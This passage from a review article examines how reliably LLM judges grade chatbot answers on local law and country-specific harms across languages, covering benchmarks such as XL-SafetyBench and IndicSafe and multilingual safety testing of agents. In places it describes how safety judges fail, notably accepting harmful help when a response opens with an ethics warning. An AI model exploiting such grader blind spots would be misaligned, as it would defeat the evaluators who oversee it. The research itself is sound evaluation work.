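Even the human graders agreed with each other less on correctness than on groundedness. The judge's grades were too high only for correctness; its average grade for groundedness almost matched the human average (1.67 against 1.63). One possible reason is that the judge wasn't given the correct answers the developers had written for each question, since the paper's description of its prompt mentions only the passages and the examples.

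On the ten questions about exam deferral, human graders gave all the chatbot's answers full marks for groundedness, but an average of only 1.37 out of 2 for correctness. An answer can repeat a passage accurately and still leave out the step that the student needs. The chatbot may also retrieve the wrong passage, as it did for four of the 36 questions whose answers were in the documents. A judge model given only that passage cannot detect that another one applies.

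Conditions cause similar trouble in public administration. Suppose a web page gives people three months to claim a heating allowance, but only one month if they moved house during the year. A chatbot that tells everyone "three months" is repeating the page's general rule, but someone who moved that year could miss the deadline by relying on it. The judge model has to compare the user's circumstances with every condition on the page, including any the chatbot left out.

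The judge gave the same correctness grade as people on 30 of the 43 answers when the chatbot ran at full precision, but on only 18 when it ran in the compressed version that an institution would use to save money. The developers note that the two set-ups also differed in other ways, and 43 answers is a small sample. The judge's grades also showed a much smaller improvement at full precision than people's grades did, so a small authority that relied on such a judge might conclude that the cheaper chatbot was almost as good.

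Grading the facts a chatbot extracts from a case file is closer to checking groundedness than correctness. If the chatbot reports that an application arrived on 3 March, the judge model can find the date in the file. To decide whether the application was late, it also needs the deadline and any exceptions. Grading extraction well therefore doesn't show that a judge model can check the legal conclusion.

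### Government web pages as the source of answers

Few authorities publish hundreds of replies to individual questions, but many publish general guidance. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website, to create 22,066 questions and answers on subjects such as benefits, tax and immigration. A model wrote the questions and reference answers, and gave each question an imagined asker with a particular age, income and region.

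The team did not show the judge the original pages because they contain many conditions. A page might have one rule for people under 18 and another for people who aren't British citizens, and the judge would have to work out which applied. A reference answer written for one imagined person avoids this problem, but only if the model that wrote it applied the conditions correctly. Because a model wrote the reference answers and three people reviewed only a sample of 100 question-and-answer pairs, the answers are weaker evidence than the Korean replies, which officials wrote.

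The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. It worked from a list of the separate claims in each answer and marked whether the reference supported each one. Majithia and colleagues report that the judge agreed closely with people on a sample, but give no agreement figure for this step.

The results suggest that the judge was too lenient. On average, Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers made nearly 17 more claims than the reference had facts. Yet the model's average score was 0.87 out of 1, which is only possible if the judge marked at least 77% of its claims as supported. If a typical reference has ten facts, the judge must have found support for at least 20 of about 27 claims. Some claims may have split a single fact in two. Otherwise, the judge must have accepted statements that were not in the reference, which might include a correct extra detail or an invented deadline.

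Britain is also an unusually easy case. Gov.uk is written in plain English, specialists in public information think well of it, and models often cite it. An evaluator in a small country may have to work from scattered notices in a language the judge model handles less well, so the same method could produce worse reference answers there.

### When official answers expire

Official answers become wrong when the rules change. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives an example from German tenancy law. A landlord ends a lease, and in February 2025 the tenant objects by email. The objection is valid, because since 1 January 2025 the law has required only a readable text that names the sender. Two months earlier, the tenant would have needed to send a signed letter. A judge model that followed the correct answer from 2024 would now reject good advice.

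Outdated official answers can even reverse a ranking of chatbots. In a test with 200 official answers, 20 might be out of date. If one chatbot's answers all match the current rules and another's all match the old ones, a judge model that grades strictly by the official answers gives the first chatbot 180 points and the second 200.

How quickly official answers go out of date depends on the kind of rule. *NitiBench+* reports that in an earlier benchmark based on Thailand's civil and commercial code, 2.3% of citations were out of date after two years. Fees, forms and benefit amounts probably change much faster. *ImmigrationQA* (2026), a set of American immigration questions and answers, labels 47.6% of its training examples as time-sensitive. The model that wrote its answers also served as the judge, so it may have overlooked its own mistakes.

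Discarding old answers is the simplest solution, but it can leave very few. The Thai researchers built a set of tax questions from official rulings, keeping only those made after 2021 that matched the latest tax code. None of the citations had expired two years later, but the set had only 50 questions.

Alternatively, an evaluator can keep older answers and record when each one was valid. Few legal benchmarks do this. The Thai team checked 53 of them from 19 jurisdictions and found that only ten dated every question and nine identified the version of the statute. The Korean fire-safety set does neither. It uses the law as it stood on 30 April 2025, after a 2022 reform split the old safety code in two. But without a date on each answer, users can't easily tell which answers a later amendment might affect.

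Many amendments don't change the answer. The Thai researchers measured a small average loss when models read the current text, and all of it came from questions where the rule had changed (0.45 points out of ten), not just the wording. A program could therefore flag every reference answer that cites an amended provision, and a person would only have to rewrite those where the rule has changed.

Letting the judge search the web is a less dependable solution. Prior and colleagues tested models on 312 German questions whose answers depend on the date. Web search improved the answers unevenly, and models tended to apply new rules to events that took place under old ones. Restricting the search to versions of the rules in force on the relevant date worked much better. The study tested models that answer questions, but a judge that searches for the rule could easily make the same mistakes.

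### Checking whether a document is still in force

An evaluator could also give the judge a register of which documents have replaced others, but an incomplete register can mislead the judge. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet standards, which replace one another much as regulations do. Each judge read an answer that cited an outdated standard, along with the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new standards. In some runs it also saw a register entry that still listed the old standard as in force. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

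| Judge | Without the register | With the incomplete register |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges mostly followed the register rather than the documents they were given. Changing the entry to state only that no replacement was recorded did not help. Telling the judges that the register was incomplete, or describing the entry as an unverified note, led every judge except Gemma to catch most of the errors it had been missing because of the register. But with these changes, the judges also wrongly objected more often to standards that a later document had amended but not replaced.

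When the register was correct, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation, but a simple program that looks up each document would too. It may therefore be better to have a program check the register and have the judge compare the documents without seeing the program's result. If the two disagree, someone can check with the agency.

The judges may also do less well with law than their success without the register suggests. Every standard they wrongly flagged while it was still in force had a title nearly identical to the newer document's, and Shah and colleagues suspect that the judges took this similarity as a sign that the standard had been replaced. Regulations that amend earlier ones often have similar titles too. The judges were also given the newer document, whereas an evaluator in a small jurisdiction may not know that it exists. If an agency changes a filing deadline in a circular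 and never updates its website, a judge model that has only the old page will mark the old deadline as correct.

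## Judge models compared with native speakers on country-specific harms

Developers who test chatbots for harm in many countries rarely hire a lawyer in each one, and more often ask native speakers to check a sample of the judge model's grades. Native speakers are cheaper and easier to find than lawyers, and they notice things an outsider would miss, such as an insult that is offensive in only one language. But researchers usually ask them whether a response is harmful, not whether it misstates local law or helps someone break it.

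### Ten countries and a category for legal traps

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains tests for ten countries: France, Germany, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, India, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Each country's tests are in one language, such as Hindi for India.

For each country, there are 450 requests for help with something harmful. Half of the subcategories are the same everywhere, such as phone scams and election disinformation, and half are specific to the country. A South Korean example is fraud involving *jeonse*, a system in which tenants give their landlord a very large deposit. The judge model decides whether the chatbot's response gives harmful help.

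Another 100 requests per country are ordinary, but each contains a detail that would cause offence or legal trouble there. For example, someone in Türkiye mentions a plan to throw away bread, which many people there consider disrespectful. The judge checks whether the response addresses the problem. A quarter of these requests are in the Legal Landmines category, which covers laws on insulting the monarch, blasphemy, photography, drugs and online speech.

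The main judge was GPT-5.2. To check it, one native speaker from each of seven countries graded 100 responses to harmful requests and 50 responses to ordinary ones.

| | Responses | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 700 | 82.9% | 0.66 |
| Ordinary requests with a hidden problem | 350 | 87.6% | 0.75 |

These are good results for a judge model. The lower kappa equals the two lawyers' agreement with each other in the three-city study, though on a different task. But each country had only one annotator, so nobody knows how often a second person would have given the same grade. While building the benchmark, Choi and colleagues had two people per country rate, on a five-point scale, how offensive it would be to break each norm. The two raters' agreement was only moderate (a weighted kappa of 0.50), though agreement on a yes-or-no question might well be higher.

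The figures also pool all seven countries. Agreement on harmful requests would still be 82.9% if the judge matched the annotators on 86% of responses in six countries and only 64% in the seventh.

Nobody checked the judge against human graders for France, Indonesia or Türkiye. By the judge's count, ten leading models noticed the hidden problem in 38.5% of the Turkish requests on average, compared with 69.5% of the American ones. Without human grades from Türkiye, it is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from the models and how much from the judge overlooking their remarks about Turkish customs.

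### Two judges that agree with each other more than with people

Choi and colleagues also used two other judges to grade the responses for five of the countries. The table shows the kappa for each pair of graders.

| Graders | Harmful requests (500) | Ordinary requests (250) |
|---|---|---|
| People and GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| People and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| People and Qwen3.5 397B | 0.69 | 0.71 |
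| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 397B | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B | 0.84 | 0.78 |

On harmful requests, Gemini and Qwen agreed with each other much more than either did with people. Gemini differed from the annotators on 19.7% of the responses and Qwen on 15.8%. If these differences had been unrelated, both judges would have contradicted the annotator on about 16 of the 500 responses. The kappa of 0.84 between the two judges implies that they did so on roughly 70, so when Qwen disagreed with a person, Gemini nearly always agreed with Qwen.

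Shared errors, which are common on general questions, would explain this. The two models may have learned similar standards for what counts as harmful. If so, using Gemini to check Qwen would reveal very little.

But the annotator may have been wrong. The instructions told annotators to go with their first impression when unsure, and if one made a mistake, both judges would seem to have made the same error. The judges also used different criteria from the annotators, so they may both have applied a rule that the annotators never saw. To find out, two more people from each country could regrade those 70 or so responses without seeing the earlier grades. If they agreed with the original annotator, the judges probably share a blind spot.

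Choi and colleagues also tested whether judge errors could change their main findings. They ran 1,000 simulations that randomly flipped some of the judge's grades, at rates based on how often it disagreed with people. The ranking of the models barely changed, with average rank correlations between 0.933 and 0.975. This is partly because the models' shares of harmful responses differed so widely, from 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3 among the ten leading models.

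Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations do not rule out systematic bias. A judge that has never learned a country's photography law will make the same mistake on every response that involves it. Unlike random flips, which partly cancel out over hundreds of responses, this repeated mistake could make every chatbot look safer in that country than it is.

### Ten languages and five kinds of harm

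*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of a larger exercise that Singapore's AI safety institute led with counterparts from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two older models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. A third model, unnamed in the report, graded the responses, and then native speakers graded them.

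| Language | Judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The judge seemed to do better in Kiswahili than in Japanese, more likely because of differences between the annotators than because it understood Kiswahili better. Annotators could see the judge's grade while they worked, and some may have deferred to it more than others. Several languages also had only one annotator. The Japanese team recommended hiding the grades in future.

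The percentages may include disagreements about whether a response counted as a refusal, as well as about harm. The French team reports that the judge and the annotators agreed in 97% of cases on whether a response was acceptable. That implies 3% disagreement, so the 8.3% figure probably measures something else.

The Japanese team published the most detailed results. The table below adds up the team's figures for both models on the four harm categories other than attempts to override instructions.

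| | People: unacceptable | People: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge rejects | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| Judge accepts | 59 (false passes) | 689 | 748 |
| Total | 111 | 689 | 800 |

The judge never rejected a response that people accepted, but it accepted more than half of the responses that people rejected. The Japanese team considers the judge promising as a screening tool because it raised no false alarms. For legal harm, though, an evaluator would usually want a screen that catches nearly every bad answer, even if it also flags some good ones that a lawyer then has to clear.

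Agreement in this table is 92.6% and kappa is about 0.60, not far below GPT-5.2's 0.66 on harmful requests. A kappa in this range therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge catches even half of the harmful answers. Choi and colleagues do not report how many of GPT-5.2's errors were false passes and how many were false alarms.

In most languages, the judge was too lenient because a warning at the start of a response led it to accept the harmful help that followed. One Telugu prompt asked how to run an advertising campaign with a faked video of a brand's spokesperson. One model listed the steps and added a short section on ethics, which the judge cited as its reason for accepting the response. A judge might be just as lenient with a chatbot that gives the wrong deadline and then suggests checking with a local lawyer.

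The judge missed dangerous details in otherwise sensible Farsi advice. One prompt asked what to do about a neighbour making unlicensed firearms. The judge accepted both the English response, which advised avoiding direct contact and telling the authorities, and the Farsi response, which recommended talking to the neighbour.

The judge also raised some false alarms. When a Kiswahili prompt asked what to do about a hacked online tax account, the chatbot explained how to view the account's transactions. This didn't really answer the question, but it was hardly dangerous, and the judge still marked it unacceptable.

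### A copyright case that depended on the country

One prompt in the joint exercise treated copying T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* as a copyright violation. Vij and colleagues report that Canada's team objected to this prompt. Eliot died in 1965, and his copyright in Canada expired at the start of 2016, 50 years after his death. A country that protects works for 70 years after an author's death would normally protect Eliot's until the end of 2035.

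The language of the prompt doesn't show which law applies. The team translated this prompt into Hong Kong Cantonese but graded the responses from the point of view of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The Cantonese text alone would have given a judge model no indication that Canadian law was relevant. The team lists the judge's failure to consider the region among its main complaints but does not give the judge's grade for this prompt.

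The Korean section mentions a similar case, in which only one of the two models' responses to a prompt was consistent with Korean law, but it doesn't describe the law or give the judge's grades. Across ten languages, the report contains only a couple of cases that clearly depended on a particular country's law. This is unsurprising, because the prompts were mostly translations of general tests written in English or Japanese.

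Some graders did not live where most speakers of the language live. Canada's institute graded the Farsi and Telugu responses as well as the Cantonese ones, and Australia graded the Mandarin ones. A native speaker of Telugu in Canada can tell whether a response is fluent and whether it encourages a crime, but may not know the current rent rules in Hyderabad.

### Agents that carry out tasks

A later exercise by the same network tested agents, which are models that use tools such as email or banking software to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. In each of nine languages, two agents attempted 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Two judge models graded the full record of what each agent did, and so did native speakers. This time, the organisers kept the judges' grades off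 the main annotation sheet so that they would influence the native speakers less.

*International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the larger judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, with an average of about 23%. The smaller judge disagreed on 23% to 41%, with an average of about 28%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, although Kiswahili had been among the four languages with the least disagreement in the earlier exercise. The new annotation sheet may not explain that change, because the tasks, agents and judges had all changed too, but the result is another reason to distrust the earlier figure.

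Some of these disagreements had nothing to do with harm, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to complete it. Other errors were serious. In one case, both judges classified a task as harmless even though it required the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account. In others, an agent started on a harmful task and then paused to ask for more details. People failed it for starting, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished.

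Both judges were usually more lenient than people, but they were stricter in Mandarin. An evaluator therefore can't use a judge's measured leniency in one language to correct its grades in another.

### South Asian languages

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested ten models on 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. The prompts covered subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics. GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen people who spoke English and at least one of the languages then labelled 3,000 of those responses.

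The average kappa between the judge and the annotators was 0.64, ranging from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. With about 250 responses per language, each figure could easily be off by 0.08, so the order of the languages in between is unreliable. By subject, agreement was highest on harmful instructions (0.71) and health misinformation (0.70), and lowest on prompts that the researchers had deliberately made ambiguous (0.56). Kappa among the annotators was 0.67, so the judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other.

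In a separate check of 400 responses, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that GPT-4o had labelled 33 unsafe responses as safe and 15 harmless ones as unsafe. They don't report how many of the 400 were unsafe. If GPT-4o labelled 18.7% of them unsafe, as it did across the whole benchmark, it missed about a third of the unsafe responses.

A test in a country's language may not cover harms specific to that country. The researchers wrote the prompts in English, many of them about India, and had them translated. One prompt, for example, is a request for ways to spread rumours about elections in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. A Nepali speaker who grades the answer is assessing advice about Indian politics. The kappa for Nepali, whether high or low, is therefore very little evidence of whether the judge would recognise an answer that is unlawful in Nepal.

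### Seven judges and a private Chinese policy

The Chinese benchmark C-SafeQA tests judges against a written policy. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) divided a Chinese technology company's internal safety policy into 269 specific risks and wrote prompts for each one. Four models answered both the original prompts and altered versions, producing 37,660 prompt-response pairs. The researchers then ran seven specialised safety judge models, including Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard.

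No judge both caught the largest share of unsafe responses and wrongly rejected the smallest share of safe ones, so evaluators have to decide which error matters more before choosing a judge. All seven judges missed more unsafe responses when the harmful meaning was concealed than when it was stated openly.

Models set most of the labels used as the correct answers. Three large models first graded each response. When all three agreed, Yang, Huang and colleagues accepted their label, and safety experts inspected a random 20% of those cases. When two models outvoted the third, a fourth model decided the label and the experts inspected 40% of cases. When all three gave different labels, the fourth model decided and the experts inspected 80%. The experts' labels replaced the models' labels in every case they inspected.

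This is a sensible way to use limited expert time if the models are right when they agree. But if all three make the same mistake, there is an 80% chance that no expert will check the wrong label. The benchmark would then score a judge that makes the same mistake above one that answers correctly. This could happen often for rules that rarely appear in training data.

The policy is also private, so outsiders cannot check how closely it follows Chinese law. Each judge received the responses in its own recommended format and has its own definition of what is unsafe, so some apparent errors may be disagreements with the company's policy. An evaluator who used a local statute instead of the policy would face the same problem.

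### Native speakers and lawyers as yardsticks

Annotators for XL-SafetyBench had to judge whether a motivated person could use the response to get closer to the harmful goal. This test works well when the goal is obviously harmful, such as defrauding tenants, but badly when only a statute makes the act harmful.

In an invented example, 50 chatbot answers explain how to record a phone call without telling the other person, in a country that forbids it. A local lawyer would reject all 50. Neither the judge model nor a native speaker knows the law, so the judge accepts 48 answers and the speaker accepts 47. They therefore agree on at least 45 of the 50, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that the judge is accurate. Adding more native speakers might only make the agreement look more convincing.

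Most annotators in these studies were probably not lawyers. Choi and colleagues required each annotator to have lived in the country for at least 15 years, hold a degree and know at least one of six fields: law, AI safety, responsible AI, linguistics, social science or computer science. One of the paper's authors works at an Indian law firm, but the paper does not report how many annotators had legal training. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri recruited annotators for their language skills, and their guidelines suggested using Google Translate if needed.

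Even the results for Legal Landmines are weak evidence about law. If the sample of 350 ordinary requests followed the benchmark's proportions, about 88 of them came from that category. The judge and the annotators agreed on 87.6% of all 350 requests, which leaves about 43 disagreements. Agreement on the legal requests could therefore be anywhere from about 51%, if all 43 disagreements were in that category, to 100%, if none were.

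The way Choi and colleagues chose the laws probably also made them easier. Annotators ranked the candidates by how strongly people in the country would react to a violation. This favours laws that a long-term resident has probably heard of, such as a ban on insulting the monarch. A 14-day deadline for returning a rental deposit would not make the list, because few people outside the rental business would be outraged if a landlord took 16 days.

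Graders also have to notice that a law is relevant. The ten leading models recognised a cultural or legal problem 83.2% of the time when a question raised it directly, but only 49.9% of the time when the same problem was one detail in a longer request. The longer requests differed in other ways too, so burying the detail may not explain the whole drop. But a judge model that has to find the legal problem itself could easily miss it for the same reason, and so could a person. The annotation sheet for XL-SafetyBench contained the request and the response but had no column for the rule.

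Some disputes that looked like differences of opinion may have been legal questions. Seah and colleagues mention that annotators disagreed about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. They describe such cases as subjective and recommend settling the criteria in advance. In many countries, though, a privacy statute or a rule on medical confidentiality largely answers the question. A lawyer could have looked up the answer for each country, and the answers might have differed.

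Native speakers may be better graders than lawyers for some tasks. Vij and colleagues found that Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation and decline only later, because a blunt refusal can seem rude. The judge model often failed to recognise these as refusals, while a native speaker understood them easily. Someone who grew up with a language is also likely to be better at judging whether a joke is a slur. A lawyer who learned the language for work might miss both the indirect refusal and the slur.

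A native speaker can also grade a legal answer reliably if someone supplies the rule. In the South Korean fire-safety study, two people without specialised legal training agreed closely once they had the agency's official replies. An evaluator could have a lawyer write one sentence for each prompt, such as "recording a call without telling the other person is a crime here", and have native speakers use it to grade the answers.

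None of these studies had native speakers and local lawyers grade the same responses, so nobody knows how often the two groups would disagree. A small trial could measure this by having both groups and the judge model grade 200 responses, 100 on general harms and 100 that depend on a local statute. The evaluator could then compare the judge model's grades with each group's on each set. Native speakers and lawyers would probably give similar grades on the general harms. If their grades differed widely on the responses that depend on a statute, evaluators would have to stop treating agreement with native speakers as evidence that a judge model can grade legal harm.

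### The missing countries

XL-SafetyBench includes no country in Africa, Latin America or the Pacific. Its smallest country by population is the United Arab Emirates, with more than ten million people. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that Western Europe is overrepresented compared with South Asia, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Kenya was the only African country in the joint exercises, and neither exercise tested Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. IndicSafe leaves out Dhivehi and Dzongkha, the national languages of the Maldives and Bhutan.

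Adding languages would not fill all of these gaps, because many small countries share a language with a much larger one. French is an official language in 27 countries, and a judge's agreement with annotators from France does not show that it can grade harms under the law of Gabon. Choi and colleagues plan to compare countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina. This would at least separate errors caused by the language from errors caused by a lack of knowledge about the country, but Mexico and Argentina are still large. A harder test would pair France with Gabon or Britain with Jamaica, using prompts for which the two countries' laws require different grades.

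## Consistency of grades across languages

An evaluator can find some of a judge model's errors without expert grades by showing it the same question and answer in two languages. If the judge accepts the answer in one language and rejects it in the other, at least one grade is wrong. Translators are usually easier to find than local lawyers, and some test questions already exist in many languages.

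### Correct answers in 25 languages

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five judge models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, which its developers trained specifically for multilingual use. The judges graded answers to reading and school mathematics questions, translations, summaries and dialogues. The five tasks together covered 25 languages, but no single task covered them all. Each judge marked every answer as correct or incorrect, and separately graded it from 1 to 5.

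Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. They treated each language as a grader, so a judge that gave the same grade in every language would score 1. They report an average of about 0.3, but the values in their results table average 0.21. GPT-4o, the most consistent judge, averaged 0.29.

These kappa values understate how consistent the judges were. Every answer in the test was correct, so a good judge would accept nearly all of them, and kappa then counts most of the agreement between languages as chance. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the reading answers and had a kappa of only 0.14, but that works out to the same verdict in any two languages about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, on summaries, but it accepted only 65.6% of them, and its verdicts in two languages matched about 79% of the time.

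Language had a clear effect on consistency. On reading questions, the kappa between a judge's English verdicts and its German or Spanish ones ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On mathematics, the kappa between English and Telugu was as low as 0.002. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised kappa on reading questions from 0.25 to 0.32, but also adding a more detailed rubric lowered it to 0.22.

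To reduce this inconsistency, Fu and Liu tried a majority vote of the three open models. The vote was more consistent than the worst model in eight of ten comparisons, but more consistent than the best model in only two. Voting therefore mainly helps an evaluator who does not know which model is the weakest.

Taking a majority vote across languages can lower a judge's accuracy. *When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026), a follow-up study, had Qwen 2.5 7B grade several translations of each item and took the majority verdict, which lowered accuracy on a test of causal reasoning from 58.6% to 49.0%. Showing the judge its conflicting verdicts and reasons, then asking it to grade again, raised accuracy to 63.4%. The same method raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 85.5% to 88.6%. With local law, this method would probably help only if the judge recalled the right rule in at least one of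 the languages.

### Higher grades in languages with less text

Kappa doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient in a given language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had judges grade the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Average grades on a five-point scale differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages, and answers in languages with less text on the web tended to get higher grades. Hindi and Hebrew were near the top, and Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom.

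Two newer judges showed the same pattern on safety questions. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages was 0.63 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 1.28 for Qwen3-32B. With one pass mark for every language, pass rates differed by up to 20 percentage points with GPT-4.1-mini and 33 with Qwen3-32B. Judges tended to give higher scores when they were less certain about the text, but this did not explain the whole difference.

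A judge model may be most lenient in the languages of places where it is least reliable on the law, which is a bad combination for grading legal harm. The usual tests, which compare two answers, can miss this leniency because the judges still picked the better answer more than 90% of the time.

*LEXam* (2025) found no significant effect of language when judges graded law exam answers in English and German. But its statistics imply a sample of only about 13 English and 37 German answers, and models are trained on a great deal of text in both languages.

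### Rankings in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian

Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, had six models write customer-support dialogues in three related languages under identical settings, with the same mix of industries, customer problems and lengths. GPT-5-mini then graded 100 dialogues per model in each language. Chung and Freienthal argue that if the judge works equally well in all three languages, it should rank the six models in much the same order in each.

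The paper compares rankings by Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and -1 the reverse. Tau was at least 0.70 for grammar, readability and fluency. For coherence, the paper reports -0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and -0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian, and concludes that judges can't be trusted to assess coherence in a new language without local calibration. Its average coherence grades don't support this.

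| Model that wrote the dialogues | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command-R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

The order is almost the same in every column, and tau calculated from these averages is above 0.8 for each pair of languages. The paper's appendix also describes the coherence rankings for Finnish and Hungarian as stable. The reported breakdown may therefore be an error.

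Rankings did change on another measure, in which the judge tried to work out the original settings, such as the industry and the customer's problem, from the finished dialogue. GPT-4.1-mini's dialogues scored highest in Estonian (0.62) but only 0.34 in Finnish, well behind Llama 3.3 70B. However, the models wrote new dialogues in each language, so the change may come from the dialogues rather than the judge's standards. Chung and Freienthal acknowledge they can't fully rule this out.

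Three native speakers also graded 100 of the Estonian dialogues for comparison with the judge's scores. They found 84% of the dialogues coherent, but noted that many phrases sounded translated from English. They agreed only modestly with one another (kappa 0.385 for coherence and 0.321 for fluency), so no judge could have matched all three closely. There were no human grades for Finnish or Hungarian.

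### Damaged answers and trained judges

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests judge models without human grades by pairing good answers with damaged copies. A program cuts sentences, shuffles them, changes numbers, removes names or adds repetition, and the judge should pick the original. A compressed version of Qwen 2.5 7B picked the original 82% of the time in English, 84% in Hindi, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili. When the two answers swapped places, its verdict stayed the same for 63% of the English pairs but only 48% of the Swahili ones.

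The test used ten original answers per language, so these differences are rough estimates. KC describes a 23-point gap between Hindi and Swahili on a combined reliability score, but the scores are 0.714 and 0.550, a gap of 16 points.

The method would suit legal deadlines. Once a lawyer has confirmed an answer that gives a deadline of 14 days, a program can produce versions that say 10, 21 or 30, and an evaluator can check whether the judge model rejects the wrong versions in each language.

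If a judge does badly in a little-used language, a developer could train it further. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) trained judges for English, Spanish and Basque in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*. On a test that resembled the training data, a small model already fluent in Basque reached a correlation of 0.805 with the intended scores, compared with 0.700 for GPT-5.2. But GPT-4o had written each answer to match its intended score, so no person had graded the answers.

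On a different test, training made a larger Basque model worse. Its correlation with human grades in Basque fell from 0.424 to 0.336, while GPT-5.2 reached 0.606 without extra training. The trained model lost accuracy particularly on factuality and logical correctness, the qualities that matter most for legal answers. A developer who has only general training examples would probably do better with a stronger judge.

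Zubiaga and colleagues also found that rubrics can stay in English. On the first test, judges trained with English rubrics had a correlation of 0.73 with the intended scores, compared with 0.56 for judges trained on fully translated material. In Chung and Freienthal's study, translating GPT-5-mini's instructions into Estonian changed its average grades by less than 0.05. The English prompt therefore probably does not explain the lenient grades in the Polish exam study.

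### How often researchers check

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* recorded how researchers checked their judges in the 33 of 650 papers that dealt with multilingual or low-resource settings. Twenty-three compared the judge with human grades or known correct labels in at least one language. Two tested only whether the judge was consistent with itself, and eight did not check it.

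Some of the checks in the 23 papers are weak. One team built a judge to grade dialogue in five languages but compared it with people only in English. Three of the eight papers without a check graded text in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yorùbá. None of the 33 papers covered a Pacific Island language or an indigenous language of the Americas.

### Errors that repeat in every language

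A judge model can grade consistently across languages and still be wrong. A judge that accepts every answer is perfectly consistent. One that has learned that every landlord has 30 days to return a deposit can be too, because it will reject the correct answer of 14 days in English, Estonian and Swahili alike.

Inconsistency between languages gives only a minimum for a judge's error rate. If a judge's verdicts in two languages differ on 21% of answers, one verdict in each of those pairs must be wrong, so its average error rate across the two languages is at least 10.5%. In Fu and Liu's study, GPT-4o's verdicts on summaries differed about that often. Its true error rate was 34%, because it rejected 34% of the summaries and all of them were correct.

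Comparing grades across languages probably misses a larger share of errors for local law, because a rule the judge never learned is missing in every language. Comparing several judges can also miss errors they share, and XL-SafetyBench found that two judges agreed with each other more than with native speakers.

### Separating language from jurisdiction

Translation tests can't detect a judge that reads the language well but applies the wrong country's law. Someone in Vienna might ask in German about a rental contract, and the judge might grade the answer by the law of Germany. The prompt for *GPBam*, the German exam benchmark, tells models to assume that only German law applies, which they couldn't determine from the language alone. The same error can happen in English, as the differences between Los Angeles, London and Sydney showed.

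Comparing results when only the law changes and when only the language changes can separate these causes. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) makes both comparisons for models that answer questions. The test had 60 questions on the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and 60 on its Saudi counterpart, each in English and Arabic. Most asked which article covers a given subject, and some had no correct article. The table shows the share of correct responses.

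| Model | EU law | Saudi law | Asked in English | Asked in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

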